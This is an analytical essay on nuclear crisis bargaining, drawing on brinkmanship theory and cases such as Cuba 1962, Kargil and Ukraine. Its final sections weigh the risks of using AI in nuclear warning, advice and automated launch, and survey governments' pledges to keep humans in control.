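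If Kim and Jeong's respondents were worried about future American presidents, more weapons would do little to reassure them. Hersman describes a deal in which the United States would reduce its troops in South Korea but keep nuclear forces reserved for the country's defense, even during a crisis with China. The two countries would also produce arms jointly and sign a new economic and security pact. She expects such a deal to falter, perhaps after giving South Korea time to build its own arsenal. Hersman thinks South Korea is more likely to decide to build a bomb under a later president, in 2030 or after, because President Lee strongly prefers American protection.

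## How do leaders behave in nuclear crises?

An ally that doubts its guarantee wants to know what its patron's leader would do in a crisis. In the simple model of a guarantee, that leader can only fight or stay out, and a nuclear war starts only if someone chooses it. Starting a nuclear war against an opponent with a second-strike capability would be suicidal, so few people would believe a threat to do it. Schelling argued that a leader can instead threaten to raise the risk of war. Putting bombers on alert or stopping another country's ships makes it more likely that an accident, a misread order or a frightened officer will set off a war that neither government wants. Schelling called this a "threat that leaves something to chance". Brinkmanship means deliberately using this shared risk to make the other side give way first.

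### How much risk is worth running?

Suppose a state values winning a dispute at W, conceding at S and a nuclear disaster at D. It can win by standing firm, but there is a chance r that events will get out of control first. Standing firm is then worth (1 − r)W + rD on average, which is better than conceding as long as

r < (W − S) / (W − D).

The right-hand side is the state's critical risk. If winning is worth 10, conceding 0 and disaster −90, the critical risk is 10/100, or 10 percent. *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense* (Powell 2003) calls the same quantity a state's resolve. A patron can raise its critical risk by tying its hands, which means making concession worse for itself. If conceding is worth −5 to the patron instead of 0, because other allies would stop trusting it, its critical risk rises to 15 percent.

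Leaders usually face the risk of a crisis in stages. Suppose each round carries a 3 percent chance of disaster, and a state will concede after the next round if its opponent has not. Given what the state stands to gain and lose, suppose one more round is worth the risk if the opponent has at least a 28 percent chance of giving way. The same threshold applies in the second, third and fourth rounds, because the danger the state has already survived no longer affects its choice. But four rounds together carry a risk of 1 − 0.97⁴, or about 11.5 percent. Two states with these stakes could reach that total even though neither would have accepted it at the start for a certain victory, because each round seemed worthwhile on its own.

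Powell compares brinkmanship to an auction in which states bid risk instead of money. The higher bidder wins, but both sides face the level of risk reached when the loser drops out. A state that knew it was less resolute would not bid, so crises occur only when the balance of resolve is unclear. As a crisis continues, each side learns that the other is more resolute than it thought, until one decides that holding out is no longer worth the risk.

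This makes the states in Powell's model cautious. In one example, each state thinks there is an even chance that the other's critical risk is 10 percent or less. A state whose own critical risk is 10 percent then runs a risk of only about 1.5 percent, because holding out longer would improve its chance of winning without guaranteeing it. The four-round example is most dangerous for a leader who keeps expecting the opponent to give up instead of learning in this way.

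Reiter includes brinkmanship among the devices that leaders avoid because they could lead to the wrong war. Powell replies to earlier critics that reluctance is not evidence against brinkmanship theory, since leaders in the theory dislike every step and continue only because backing down looks worse. His reply is fair, but it means that leaders' fear is consistent with both accounts. A better test is whether leaders used the risk of war to put pressure on each other. The Cuban missile crisis is the best-documented case.

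### Cuba, October 1962

In 1962 the Soviet Union secretly began installing nuclear missiles in Cuba, an ally that feared an American invasion. American aircraft photographed the sites in mid-October. Kennedy's advisers debated an air strike and an invasion, but on October 22 he announced a naval blockade, which he called a quarantine, and demanded that the Soviet Union remove the missiles.

The blockade could not remove missiles already in Cuba. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara argued that its point was to send Khrushchev a political message, not to shoot Russians, as Bell and Macdonald (2019) recount in *How to Think About Nuclear Crises*. The United States also raised the alert level of its forces worldwide, and on October 24 its bomber and missile command went to the last alert stage before war. An Air Force general later said that the Soviets could see these moves "and we knew they could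 see them".

On October 26 Khrushchev offered to withdraw the missiles if the United States ended the blockade and promised not to invade Cuba. The next day he added the condition that the United States remove its Jupiter missiles from Turkey. Kennedy publicly accepted the first offer and secretly agreed to remove the Jupiters, and on October 28 Khrushchev announced that he would withdraw the missiles from Cuba.

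By then several events were beyond both leaders' control. On October 27 a Soviet commander in Cuba shot down an American U-2 spy plane without Khrushchev's permission. Another U-2 strayed into Soviet airspace, and the fighters sent to protect it carried nuclear-tipped missiles that their pilots could have fired on their own authority. American ships dropped depth charges near a Soviet submarine without knowing that it had a nuclear torpedo, and its captain reportedly ordered his crew to prepare the weapon. American leaders also did not know that Soviet troops in Cuba had about a hundred nuclear warheads for short-range weapons, which the troops might have used against an invasion.

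Communication was also slow. Official messages took six hours to deliver, and Khrushchev's first offer took twelve to receive and decode. The two governments set up a direct hotline the following year.

Both leaders became more careful as the danger grew. Khrushchev had first told his ships to run the blockade, but those carrying weapons turned back. Kennedy did not retaliate for the lost U-2, although his advisers had expected to attack an anti-aircraft site if one was shot down. Both leaders also bargained without consulting their allies. Khrushchev left out Fidel Castro, who had urged a nuclear strike on the United States if it invaded Cuba. Kennedy kept the Turkish part of the deal secret, largely because he did not want to be seen trading away an ally's defenses to protect his own country.

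The case supports Schelling on the main point. The historian Marc Trachtenberg concluded that American officials accepted some risk of nuclear war and deliberately used it to influence the Soviets. It is much less clear that they knew how large the risk was. Kennedy reportedly put the odds of war at between one in three and even. A one-in-three risk of nuclear disaster would be worth running only if disaster were at most three times as bad as concession, with both measured against victory, and nobody in the White House believed that. Kennedy may have been speaking loosely or thinking of a smaller war. But he can't have included dangers he did not know about, such as the submarine's torpedo.

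### Four kinds of crisis

Bell and Macdonald argue that no single theory fits every nuclear crisis. They sort crises by whether either side has a strong incentive to use nuclear weapons first, and by how well leaders can control escalation. A state has such an incentive if its leaders see an advantage in first use and it either could destroy much of the other side's arsenal or plans to use nuclear weapons to stop a conventional defeat. Control depends on secure command of the weapons, clear red lines, good communication, and keeping conventional fighting away from nuclear forces.

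| | Leaders can control escalation | Leaders have little control |
|---|---|---|
| **Weak incentive to use nuclear weapons first** | Stability-instability: Doklam, 2017 | Brinkmanship: Cuba, 1962 |
| **Strong incentive to use nuclear weapons first** | Staircase: Kargil, 1999 | Firestorm: a possible US–North Korean crisis |

At Doklam, India and China sent hundreds of troops to a disputed border area near Bhutan. Both had promised not to use nuclear weapons first, their nuclear forces were far away, and neither side seriously feared a nuclear war. In a staircase crisis, leaders might deliberately escalate to nuclear use step by step. A firestorm combines that danger with the risk of losing control. Bell and Macdonald offer no historical example of a firestorm, but they argue that a crisis between the United States and North Korea could become one, because North Korea might have to use its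 weapons early or lose them, Washington might be tempted to destroy them first, and the two countries communicate badly.

The political scientists Brendan Green and Austin Long dispute the classification of Cuba in *Contrasting Views on How to Code a Nuclear Crisis* (2019) because they think the United States had a strong military reason to strike first. Soviet bombers were on low alert, American intelligence knew where the long-range forces were, and a 1961 White House study had outlined a surprise bomber attack. Kennedy told de Gaulle in June 1961 that striking first was such an advantage that the United States could not risk waiting if the Soviets attacked Europe, even if they used only conventional weapons. On this view, Cuba was much closer to a firestorm, which would give that category a historical example.

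Bell and Macdonald agree that the United States was far ahead, but doubt that this gave it a useful first strike, because the Soviets might still have destroyed several American cities. They give more weight to Kennedy's remark about the Soviets during the crisis: "They've got enough to blow us up now anyway."

Green and Long also propose merging the staircase and stability-instability types, because a losing state always has some political reason to use a nuclear weapon. Bell and Macdonald reply that merging them would make it true by definition that conventional forces never decide a nuclear crisis. Their argument is stronger. But the disagreement about Cuba shows a practical weakness in their scheme. If scholars with access to the archives cannot agree on which type Cuba was, a president in the middle of a crisis could easily misidentify the type.

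### Does a larger arsenal help?

The disagreement over Cuba is part of a wider dispute about nuclear superiority. *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (Kroenig 2013) argues that a state with a larger arsenal expects to suffer less in a nuclear war and can therefore run a greater risk. If superiority reduced the damage in the earlier example from 90 to 40, the critical risk would double to 20 percent.

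Kroenig tested this on 20 crises between nuclear-armed states from the widely used International Crisis Behavior dataset. He split them into 52 observations, each recording how one state did against one opponent. States with more warheads won more often. *The Correlates of Nuclear Crisis Outcomes*, a chapter from his later book, reports that these states were over ten times more likely to achieve their basic goals.

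Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013), in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion after studying 210 threats made between 1918 and 2001. In each, a state demanded a change in the status quo and threatened force if refused. A threat counted as successful only if the target met every demand and the challenger did not have to use force. In *Standoffs*, a chapter of their 2017 book, they report that nuclear-armed challengers succeeded 20 percent of the time and others 32 percent. After they adjusted for military strength, the stakes and other factors, the remaining gap could be due to chance. Nuclear-armed challengers also made a show of force about as often as others (78 percent against 74 percent).

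Sechser and Fuhrmann explain that nuclear weapons are useless for seizing territory intact, and that a challenger who used them would suffer far more harm than most disputes are worth. Schelling's solution was to threaten to let a crisis slip out of control, but they think this does not help much because leaders dislike giving up control.

Both sides found serious faults in the other's data. In *Debating the Benefits of Nuclear Superiority, Part III*, Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013) objected that Kroenig counted the same event twice, once as a win and once as a loss. They also rejected some of the cases he counted as victories. In 1964, for example, the United States helped Belgian troops rescue hostages in the Congo while the Soviets protested. Kroenig counted this as an American victory over the Soviet Union, although the United States had demanded nothing of the Soviets.

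Sechser and Fuhrmann's best objection is that Kroenig leaves out alliances. The Soviet Union got its way against the United States, Britain and France when the Berlin Wall went up in 1961. Kroenig compared the Soviet arsenal with the British and French arsenals separately, as if the American guarantee added nothing to their strength. This turned a defeat for the stronger alliance into four observations supporting the claim that nuclear superiority helps states win crises. When Sechser and Fuhrmann took alliances into account, the effect of superiority disappeared.

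Kroenig had opened the exchange by arguing that Sechser and Fuhrmann's data must be flawed, because in some of their tests weaker states made more successful threats. This argument is less persuasive, because surprising results are a reason to check a dataset but not enough to reject it. Sechser and Fuhrmann answered that conventional strength and the stakes did not predict the winner in Kroenig's study either.

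A bigger problem is that most of the threats in Sechser and Fuhrmann's data were not nuclear. They include South Africa's demands that its neighbors stop supporting rebels, and American demands that Iran release hostages. The results show that owning nuclear weapons does not make ordinary demands more effective, but not that a nuclear threat would fail. Success rates may also understate a state's influence, because a powerful state may ask for more, and its weakest opponents may give in before it threatens anyone. Sechser and Fuhrmann looked for such effects and found little sign of them, though they measured the stakes only roughly. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2014) noted that both studies could be right if nuclear weapons are usually poor tools of coercion but superiority matters between nuclear rivals.

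*Compelling with the Bomb* (Downes and Glaser, 2024) counts only demands backed by an open or implied nuclear threat. It finds ten since 1945, about three of which succeeded at least partly: the American threat to Japan in 1945, the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, and a Soviet threat to China in 1969. The final version, *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats* (2026), explains why the nuclear balance rarely predicts the winner. States that expect to lose a crisis usually stay out of it, so those that enter one tend to be well matched. Nuclear superiority should matter more when the threat comes as a surprise, as it did for Japan. The argument is sound, but three successes in ten are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from under 10 percent to over 60 percent.

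*The disadvantage of nuclear superiority* adds that superiority is associated with winning only when the two arsenals are similar in size. A much weaker state normally gives in before a crisis begins, unless giving in would threaten its existence. In that case it will run great risks. North Korea would fit this description. Superiority also does not seem to prevent crises. *Nuclear balance and the initiation of nuclear crises* finds that nuclear-armed states are no less likely to start one when the opponent has a superior arsenal.

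American strategists are now arguing about the same question. In *Why Strategic Superiority (Still) Doesn’t Matter*, Preble and Ruiz (2026) oppose those who want the United States to seek a superior arsenal so that it can compel its rivals. The evidence for such a policy is weak. An arsenal that can survive an attack clearly matters, but nobody has shown that adding warheads to it would make an opponent back down.

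### When nuclear stability makes small wars safer

Glenn Snyder suggested that secure nuclear forces could encourage conventional fighting. If both sides are confident that a small war will not become nuclear, they have less reason to avoid it. Scholars call this the stability-instability paradox.

Suppose a border post is worth 2 and a nuclear disaster is a loss of 90. The critical risk, below which fighting is worthwhile, is then 2/92, or just over 2 percent. If a fight over the post has a 5 percent chance of turning nuclear, neither side starts one. If better safeguards and more secure forces lower that chance to 1 percent, fighting becomes worthwhile. Ten such fights would carry a total chance of nuclear war of nearly 10 percent, whereas there would have been no fights if the chance had stayed at 5 percent. This stability-instability paradox also worries protégés, because a stable balance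 between the United States and its rivals may make a limited attack on an ally look safer.

The stability-instability paradox is difficult to test. It concerns differences in stability among nuclear-armed rivals, but earlier statistical studies compared nuclear states with non-nuclear ones, as Trager (2024) points out in *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict*.

The Kargil conflict is often cited as an example of how leaders behave in nuclear crises. In May 1999, a year after India and Pakistan had tested nuclear weapons, Pakistani soldiers and guerrillas occupied posts on the Indian side of the line that divides Kashmir. India drove them back with troops and aircraft but forbade its forces to cross the line, even though this increased Indian casualties. Both countries raised the readiness of their nuclear forces. In July, with his army close to defeat, Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz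 Sharif, flew to Washington and agreed to withdraw.

The war only partly fits the paradox. Pakistan may have felt safe enough to seize the posts because both sides now had the bomb. But India held back because it feared Pakistan would use nuclear weapons, whereas Snyder's paradox rests on confidence that neither side will. When the army chief suggested opening a second front, Prime Minister Atal Bihari Vajpayee was shocked and replied that Pakistan had a nuclear bomb. Pakistan's willingness to use nuclear weapons first limited the war but did not save Pakistan from defeat.

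India's restraint also illustrates an argument in *Threading the Needle* (2025). A state can sometimes coerce a nuclear rival through limited conventional success, but only if it stays below the rival's threshold for escalation. Such opportunities should be rare, because the restraint this requires makes winning harder.

India went much further in May 2025. Gunmen had killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir in April, and India blamed Pakistan and struck targets in that country, including in its heartland, Punjab. The two countries then fought for four days with aircraft, drones and missiles. On May 10 India hit several Pakistani air bases, one of them near the headquarters that manages Pakistan's nuclear weapons, and Pakistan struck Indian bases. A ceasefire began the same day. Trump announced it and took credit, but India said the two militaries had arranged it directly.

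Prime Minister Narendra Modi then declared that India would no longer tolerate "nuclear blackmail". Indian leaders had apparently concluded that Pakistan's red lines were farther away than they had feared in 1999. They may be right, but one short conflict is poor evidence of where those lines are. The fighting also lacked some of the geographical separation that had made Kargil easier to control. A strike on an air base can look like an attack on nuclear command, whatever the attacker intended.

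### Russia's threats over Ukraine

Russia used nuclear threats in 2022 both to deter and to compel. On the day of the invasion, President Vladimir Putin warned that anyone who interfered would face consequences they had never seen. Three days later he ordered Russia's deterrent forces onto a special alert. In September, shortly before annexing four Ukrainian regions, he said that Russia would defend its territory with all available means and that this was "not a bluff".

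The threats failed to make Ukraine surrender or to stop Western countries from arming it. Ukraine retook the city of Kherson in November, about six weeks after Russia had declared it Russian territory. But NATO sent no troops to fight and did not try to close Ukrainian airspace. It also supplied heavier weapons in stages, partly to see how Russia would react. Before the invasion, President Joe Biden had already ruled out sending troops, so the threats don't fully explain NATO's restraint. They probably made Western governments slower to send some weapons.

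Sechser and Fuhrmann would expect this mixture, since they think nuclear weapons deter far better than they compel. But deterrence and compellence can be hard to separate. *The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats*, the Arms Control Association's review of their book, notes that a nuclear state can seize territory and then rely on its weapons to deter anyone from taking it back. Russia could attempt the conquest with conventional forces and use the nuclear threat to keep NATO out.

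Deterrence also restrained Russia. It did not bomb the Polish airfields and depots through which Western weapons reached Ukraine, although doing so would have had obvious military value. Poland, unlike Ukraine, had an American security guarantee. Russia also had good conventional reasons to avoid a war with NATO, so we cannot tell from this case how much of its restraint was due to the nuclear part of that guarantee.

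### Misperception and false alarms

Leaders in Powell's model may not know how resolute an opponent is, but they learn correctly from what it does. Robert Jervis, in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), argued that real leaders often draw the wrong conclusions from an opponent's actions. They fit new information to what they already believe. They assume the other side knows their intentions are defensive, so they read its fear as hostility. They also tend to see an opponent's behavior as more planned and unified than it is.

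Leaders can mistake an unauthorized act by a local commander for a decision by the rival government. When a U-2 was shot down over Cuba, Kennedy and his advisers took it as a deliberate escalation by Moscow, but a local commander had acted without permission. If they had retaliated, Khrushchev might have taken that as the start of an invasion. Mistakes of this kind can make a crisis worse even when both leaders want to end it.

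Officials also draw conclusions from an opponent's domestic politics. In *Atomic responsiveness*, Smetana, Sukin and colleagues (2025) presented fictional crises to British members of parliament and to British and American government employees who worked on policy. All three groups found an Indian nuclear threat against Pakistan more credible when they read that the Indian public supported nuclear use. They were also more willing to endorse a nuclear strike after an Iranian chemical attack on their own troops when their own public supported it, though public support had less effect when an enemy had already used a nuclear weapon. A survey cannot reproduce the fear of a real crisis, but these participants were much closer to nuclear decision-making than the ordinary voters in most such experiments.

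The most dangerous misperception would be a false belief that an attack had begun. On September 26, 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet early-warning center near Moscow when the satellite system reported an American missile launch, and then four more. Relations were very bad, since Soviet fighters had shot down a South Korean airliner with 269 people aboard less than four weeks earlier. Petrov reported the warning as a false alarm. He reasoned that the United States would not start a nuclear war with only five missiles, he distrusted the new system, and ground radar showed nothing. Investigators later blamed sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

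Petrov's job was to tell his superiors what the system had detected. He could not have launched anything himself, and several people would still have had to make decisions after him, so it is an exaggeration to say that he alone prevented a nuclear war. But his superiors would have had only minutes to decide, and a report of an attack from the officer on duty would have been hard to ignore.

Leaders have more reason to believe an alarm during a crisis, even if the warning system is no more accurate than usual. Suppose the system never misses an attack but gives a false alarm on one day in a thousand. If the chance of a real attack on an ordinary day is one in 100,000, an alarm has only about a 1 percent chance of being real. If leaders in a crisis put the chance of an attack that day at one in a hundred, the same alarm should make them about 91 percent sure that it is real. A leader with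 an exaggerated fear of attack could therefore reason perfectly from that fear and still order retaliation for an attack that never happened.

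## Does AI in nuclear command make crises more dangerous?

Petrov rightly distrusted his warning system. An officer in his position today might be warned by an AI system with a much better record, and might find it harder to disagree. AI could help detect an attack and interpret intelligence, advise leaders on how to respond, or launch the weapons itself. Automated launch would be by far the most dangerous use, but Reiter found no state that lets a computer start a war. Using AI for warning and advice poses smaller risks, but governments are much more likely to do it.

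| Use of AI | Time | Error | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Warning and analysis** | Faster detection may give leaders extra minutes | Perhaps fewer false alarms, but people may check them less carefully | Leaders decide, using a picture that software helped to assemble |
| **Advice on options** | Staff can compare options faster, but rivals may do the same | Advice can be plausible and wrong | Leaders choose, perhaps only among the options on the screen |
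| **Launch** | Almost no delay | A false alarm could start a war | Nobody can reconsider unless the system has an override |

### Warning and analysis

AI may be able to process warning data more accurately than older systems and search a state's own command network for weaknesses. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) report both arguments in *Delegating Destruction*, but note that better data processing helps less against an enemy with a small arsenal, because a small arsenal produces less data to analyze.

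Extra minutes to decide could matter a great deal. Singer (2026), in *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, writes that leaders have traditionally had 15 to 30 minutes to confirm an attack and choose a response. Hypersonic weapons that use AI to maneuver around sensors could cut this to less than ten. Leaders in a hurry tend to settle on the first ideas they hear. In the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy's advisers proposed many of their most dangerous options in the first days and had time to drop them.

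A more accurate warning system can still lead to more mistakes if people check it less carefully. Suppose a system gives a false alarm on one day in a thousand, and officers catch nine out of ten. A false alarm then reaches the leadership about once in 10,000 days. A new system halves the number of false alarms, but the officers come to trust it and catch only six out of ten. The leadership now gets a false alarm about once in 5,000 days, twice as often as before. The new system's accuracy is also hard to establish in advance, because two nuclear-armed states have never fought a nuclear war that could supply realistic data.

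Accounts differ on how far AI has been integrated into nuclear systems. *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025), from the Swedish peace research institute SIPRI, describes rapid integration of AI into nuclear and related systems. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) say that nuclear uses are "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which is more interested in AI for planning, intelligence analysis and office work. Both could be right, because the boundary between nuclear and conventional systems is becoming less clear. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) point out that the Pentagon's plan for linking its sensors and commanders through AI includes nuclear command. Software bought for conventional war could therefore influence whether a president believes a nuclear attack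 is coming.

AI outside the nuclear chain of command could also cause a false alarm. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* describes a scenario in which an autonomous program interferes with a nuclear command network. The targeted country might have minutes to work out whether the rival government had ordered an attack or lost control of its software.

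### Do officers defer to AI?

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a computer more than its accuracy justifies. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, can be just as deadly. In 1988 the combat system of the American cruiser *Vincennes* correctly identified an aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected the identification and shot the airliner down.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, tested for both errors among 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 respondents to an earlier nine-country survey who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. Respondents had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. In most of the ten rounds, they then received a recommendation from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their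 answer. The recommendation was right or wrong at random.

In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9 percent of the time, compared with 9.0 percent for the public. In rounds where the AI was wrong, the estimates were 8.3 and 18.2 percent after adjusting for practice scores and other differences. Cadets also, sensibly, changed their answers nearly twice as often when they read that the adviser had been extensively tested. Military training may explain these results, but the experiment can't show that it does, because the cadets also had more experience with AI and took the survey in 2025, three years after the public.

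Kahn and her co-authors report that both groups rejected correct AI advice about 45 percent of the time. That figure probably overstates algorithm aversion by a lot. The totals used to calculate it roughly match the number of all easy rounds with AI advice, so they seem to include rounds in which respondents had nothing to change because their first answer already agreed with the advice.

The result on automation bias is more reliable, but the easy rounds were the ones where respondents could check the answer against a guide, which a president does not have when reading an AI assessment of a rival's intentions.

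Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, studied more senior people. In October 2023, officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges each rated nine versions of a scenario in which the Army used a new AI technology in a large war against a peer. This conjoint experiment randomly varied features including the system's precision and autonomy, who regulated it, and the number of civilians killed, to estimate the effect of each.

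On a scale from 0 to 1, officers' average trust was 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. It was 0.68 when people shared control with the AI and 0.59 when the AI was fully autonomous. Civilian deaths had the largest effect, lowering trust to 0.47 at the highest level. International regulation raised trust by about 0.09 compared with no regulation. Whether China or Russia also used the technology made no clear difference to trust.

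The officers were therefore selective, although they rated even full autonomy above the midpoint. They were rating a written description of a technology, in a war scenario that didn't mention nuclear weapons. Lushenko treats their answers as evidence about strategic decisions, but the evidence is weak, because an officer who trusts a precise targeting system may not trust its advice on whether to escalate.

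Singer thinks the worry about AI making nuclear decisions is exaggerated. He argues that political leaders are too confident in their own judgment to hand over the most important decision of their lives, and that autocrats are even less willing to share power. He also cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions.

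This is a good argument about launch, though a secret program might not appear in published requests. It is less persuasive about advice, because a computer's errors can matter even when a leader does not defer to it. A president who wrongly believes missiles are coming can use independent judgment and still order retaliation.

### Perimeter and automated retaliation

The Soviet Union came closest to automating nuclear retaliation with Perimeter, which may still operate in some form. Once someone activated it, sensors measured radiation, ground tremors and air pressure to detect nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If they detected one and the system could not communicate with the country's leaders, it treated the leaders as dead and passed the authority to launch to a lower-ranking officer in a protected bunker. Perimeter automated this delegation of authority, but the officer still had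 to decide whether to launch.

The main argument for such a system is that it makes a surprise attack on the leadership less attractive. It could also make a crisis safer, because a leader who knows that retaliation will follow in any case has less reason to launch on an unconfirmed warning. In 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued that the United States needs its own version, because hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles leave too little time for a decision. One view in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, an interview with two former American officials, is that Russia needs an automated chain of command but the United States does not. One reason to think so is that the United States keeps many of its warheads on submarines at sea, which a first strike would probably miss.

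Critics reply that software fails and enemies can hack it. Even the designers of a machine learning system may not understand why it produced a given result. Speed makes all of these problems worse. In the "flash crash" of 2010, automated trading wiped about a trillion dollars off the stock market within minutes, and although the market recovered, a nuclear strike could not be undone.

The danger of automation depends largely on what triggers it. Perimeter required actual explosions and the loss of communications, which are unlikely to happen together by accident. A system that responded to warnings alone would be far riskier. If it gave a false alarm on one day in a thousand and launched without human review, the chance of an accidental nuclear war during a month-long crisis would be about 3 percent.

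### An automated threat against NATO

Perimeter was meant for retaliation, but an aggressor might use automation to make a nuclear threat more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz argue that handing the launch decision to a computer would commit a leader to the threat more firmly than ordinary brinkmanship does.

They tested this with a scenario set in 2030, in which Russia has invaded Estonia. Putin threatens to fire at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia. In one version, Putin will make the final decision. In the other, AI will launch automatically if Russian warning systems detect a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft. British and American intelligence agencies confirm the order in both versions, and in the second they also confirm that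 the automated system is on.

The first study, in September 2023, surveyed 800 members of the British public, each of whom read one version. When the threat was automated, respondents thought Russia was 12.3 percentage points more likely to use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the red line. Automation also raised the share who strongly opposed crossing it from 10.9 to 20 percent. But between 42 and 47 percent still supported crossing it, so the automated threat did not come close to eliminating public support for defending Estonia.

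Schwartz and Horowitz had also expected automation to make Russia seem more threatening, and to increase support for military spending and for keeping British nuclear weapons. It had no significant effect on any of these. Any Russian nuclear threat may have already alarmed people so much that automation could add little. If so, an aggressor that automated a nuclear threat, rather than making an ordinary one, would face less additional backlash than one might expect.

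The second study involved about 1,060 members of the public in February 2024 and dropped the sentences stating that a computer or Putin would make the final decision. Automation again made the threat more credible. It also seemed to make people more willing to back down, but that difference could have been due to chance.

The third study, in October 2024, used the milder wording with 117 members of parliament, who each read about both an automated and a non-automated threat, in random order. They were about nine points less likely to support crossing the red line when the threat was automated. But they put the chance of Russian nuclear use at about 39 percent in both cases, and did not think automation made an accident more likely.

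| | First public study | Second public study | Members of parliament |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Threat more credible?** | Yes, by 12.3 points | Yes | No |
| **More willing to back down?** | Yes | No clear difference | Yes, by about 9 points |
| **Accident more likely?** | Yes, by over 13 points | Yes | No clear difference |

The theory being tested, that automation works by making the threat more credible, does not easily explain the politicians' answers. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have been less sure of their estimates for the automated threat and wanted to avoid the worst outcome. The politicians may also have thought that an unprecedented threat would give them a better excuse for backing down. In the brinkmanship model, a better excuse makes conceding less damaging and so lowers the risk a leader will accept, even if the danger is unchanged. Some politicians may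 also have guessed what the study was about, since they saw both versions.

In the first public study, automation made backing down more attractive, which is puzzling. It raised the perceived chance of nuclear use by 12.3 points if NATO intervened, but it raised the perceived chance of an accidental launch by slightly more if NATO did not. Backing down would therefore reduce the danger by about as much whether or not the threat was automated. Respondents may have assumed that Russia would switch the system off once NATO gave in, or they may have found the automated threat more frightening.

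In a real crisis, Russia would also have to convince others that the system existed. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, note that a state would be unlikely to share the source code, because an enemy might find a weakness in it. If automated threats work, states also have a reason to bluff about having the system. In the experiments, intelligence agencies confirmed the claim, so the results probably overstate the effect of an announcement alone. Reiter's objection to tied hands is another reason to doubt that a leader would automate a launch. But a target doesn't have to be certain to take the threat seriously. It might believe a leader who is losing a war and has little left to lose, or at least be unable to ignore the threat safely.

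### What have governments promised?

The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* lists seven of the nine nuclear-armed states as having endorsed human control over nuclear weapons in some form. It does not list Israel or North Korea.

| State | Main commitment |
|---|---|
| **United States** | A human "in the loop" for informing and carrying out the president's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons (2022, restated in May 2026) |
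| **Britain and France** | Human control of all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions on nuclear use (2022, jointly with the United States) |
| **China** | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons (2024, jointly with the United States) |
| **Russia** | Human involvement and judgment play "a decisive role" in the nuclear field (2026) |
| **India** | Decisions on nuclear weapons will stay under human control (2026) |
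| **Pakistan** | Supports human control over nuclear use and urges all nuclear-armed states to endorse it |

The Russian statement is vague but new. As recently as January 2026, Schwartz and Horowitz wrote that Russia had made no such pledge. The American commitment has some basis in law. Section 1638 of the defense authorization act for 2025 makes it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of "requiring positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

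These promises mostly concern the final decision. The law covers what happens after the president has decided, and the 2024 agreement between Presidents Biden and Xi covers only the decision itself. The American, British and French pledges also cover the information leaders use to decide, but a government could claim to comply if an officer read an AI-generated assessment and passed it on. None of the pledges limits how much of an assessment may come from AI or requires that the president be told.

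The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* proposes that, at a minimum, leaders should know when AI has produced an assessment, be able to challenge its assumptions and confidence, and have the time and authority to disregard it. Time is the hardest of these to guarantee because it depends partly on how fast the enemy's weapons arrive.

The pledges also don't specify which human must be in control. Perimeter would arguably satisfy several of them, because an officer in a bunker makes the final decision. SIPRI finds no shared definition of "human control" or "human in the loop". The Chinese scholar Tianjiao Jiang therefore wants the United States and China to agree on one, so that they cannot use the same words to justify different degrees of automation.

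The two governments reached further understandings in 2026, but these are broad. According to War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026), the Chinese account of the September summit between Trump and Xi said that AI "must be kept under human control". The American account announced a regular dialogue on AI and a communication channel for incidents. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that after the two met again in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that no "major military operation" should begin without a human involved. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how this would work or be monitored.

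Trump and Xi also met Putin in Shenzhen. Renshaw and Hunnicutt's *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that the three leaders promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but made no arms-control commitments. Daily Sabah's *Trump, Xi, Putin end historic trilateral with 'peace declaration'* lists subjects ranging from fuel supplies to United Nations reform, but not AI. Nuclear-armed states have been warier of rules written by others. Pravda.Ru's *Russia, China, and US Discuss Human Control Over Nuclear AI*, a Russian news report, says that none of them supported a United Nations resolution of December 2025 calling for exclusive human control over nuclear command.

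Verification is the main obstacle to anything stronger. Fujimoto and Benz point out that nuclear inspectors can rely on physical measurements. Under a 1987 treaty, for example, they measured neutrons to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one. Nobody has a comparable test for whether software will launch a weapon, or for how much a leader relies on its advice. A government could show inspectors a system that requires human approval and install a different one the next day.

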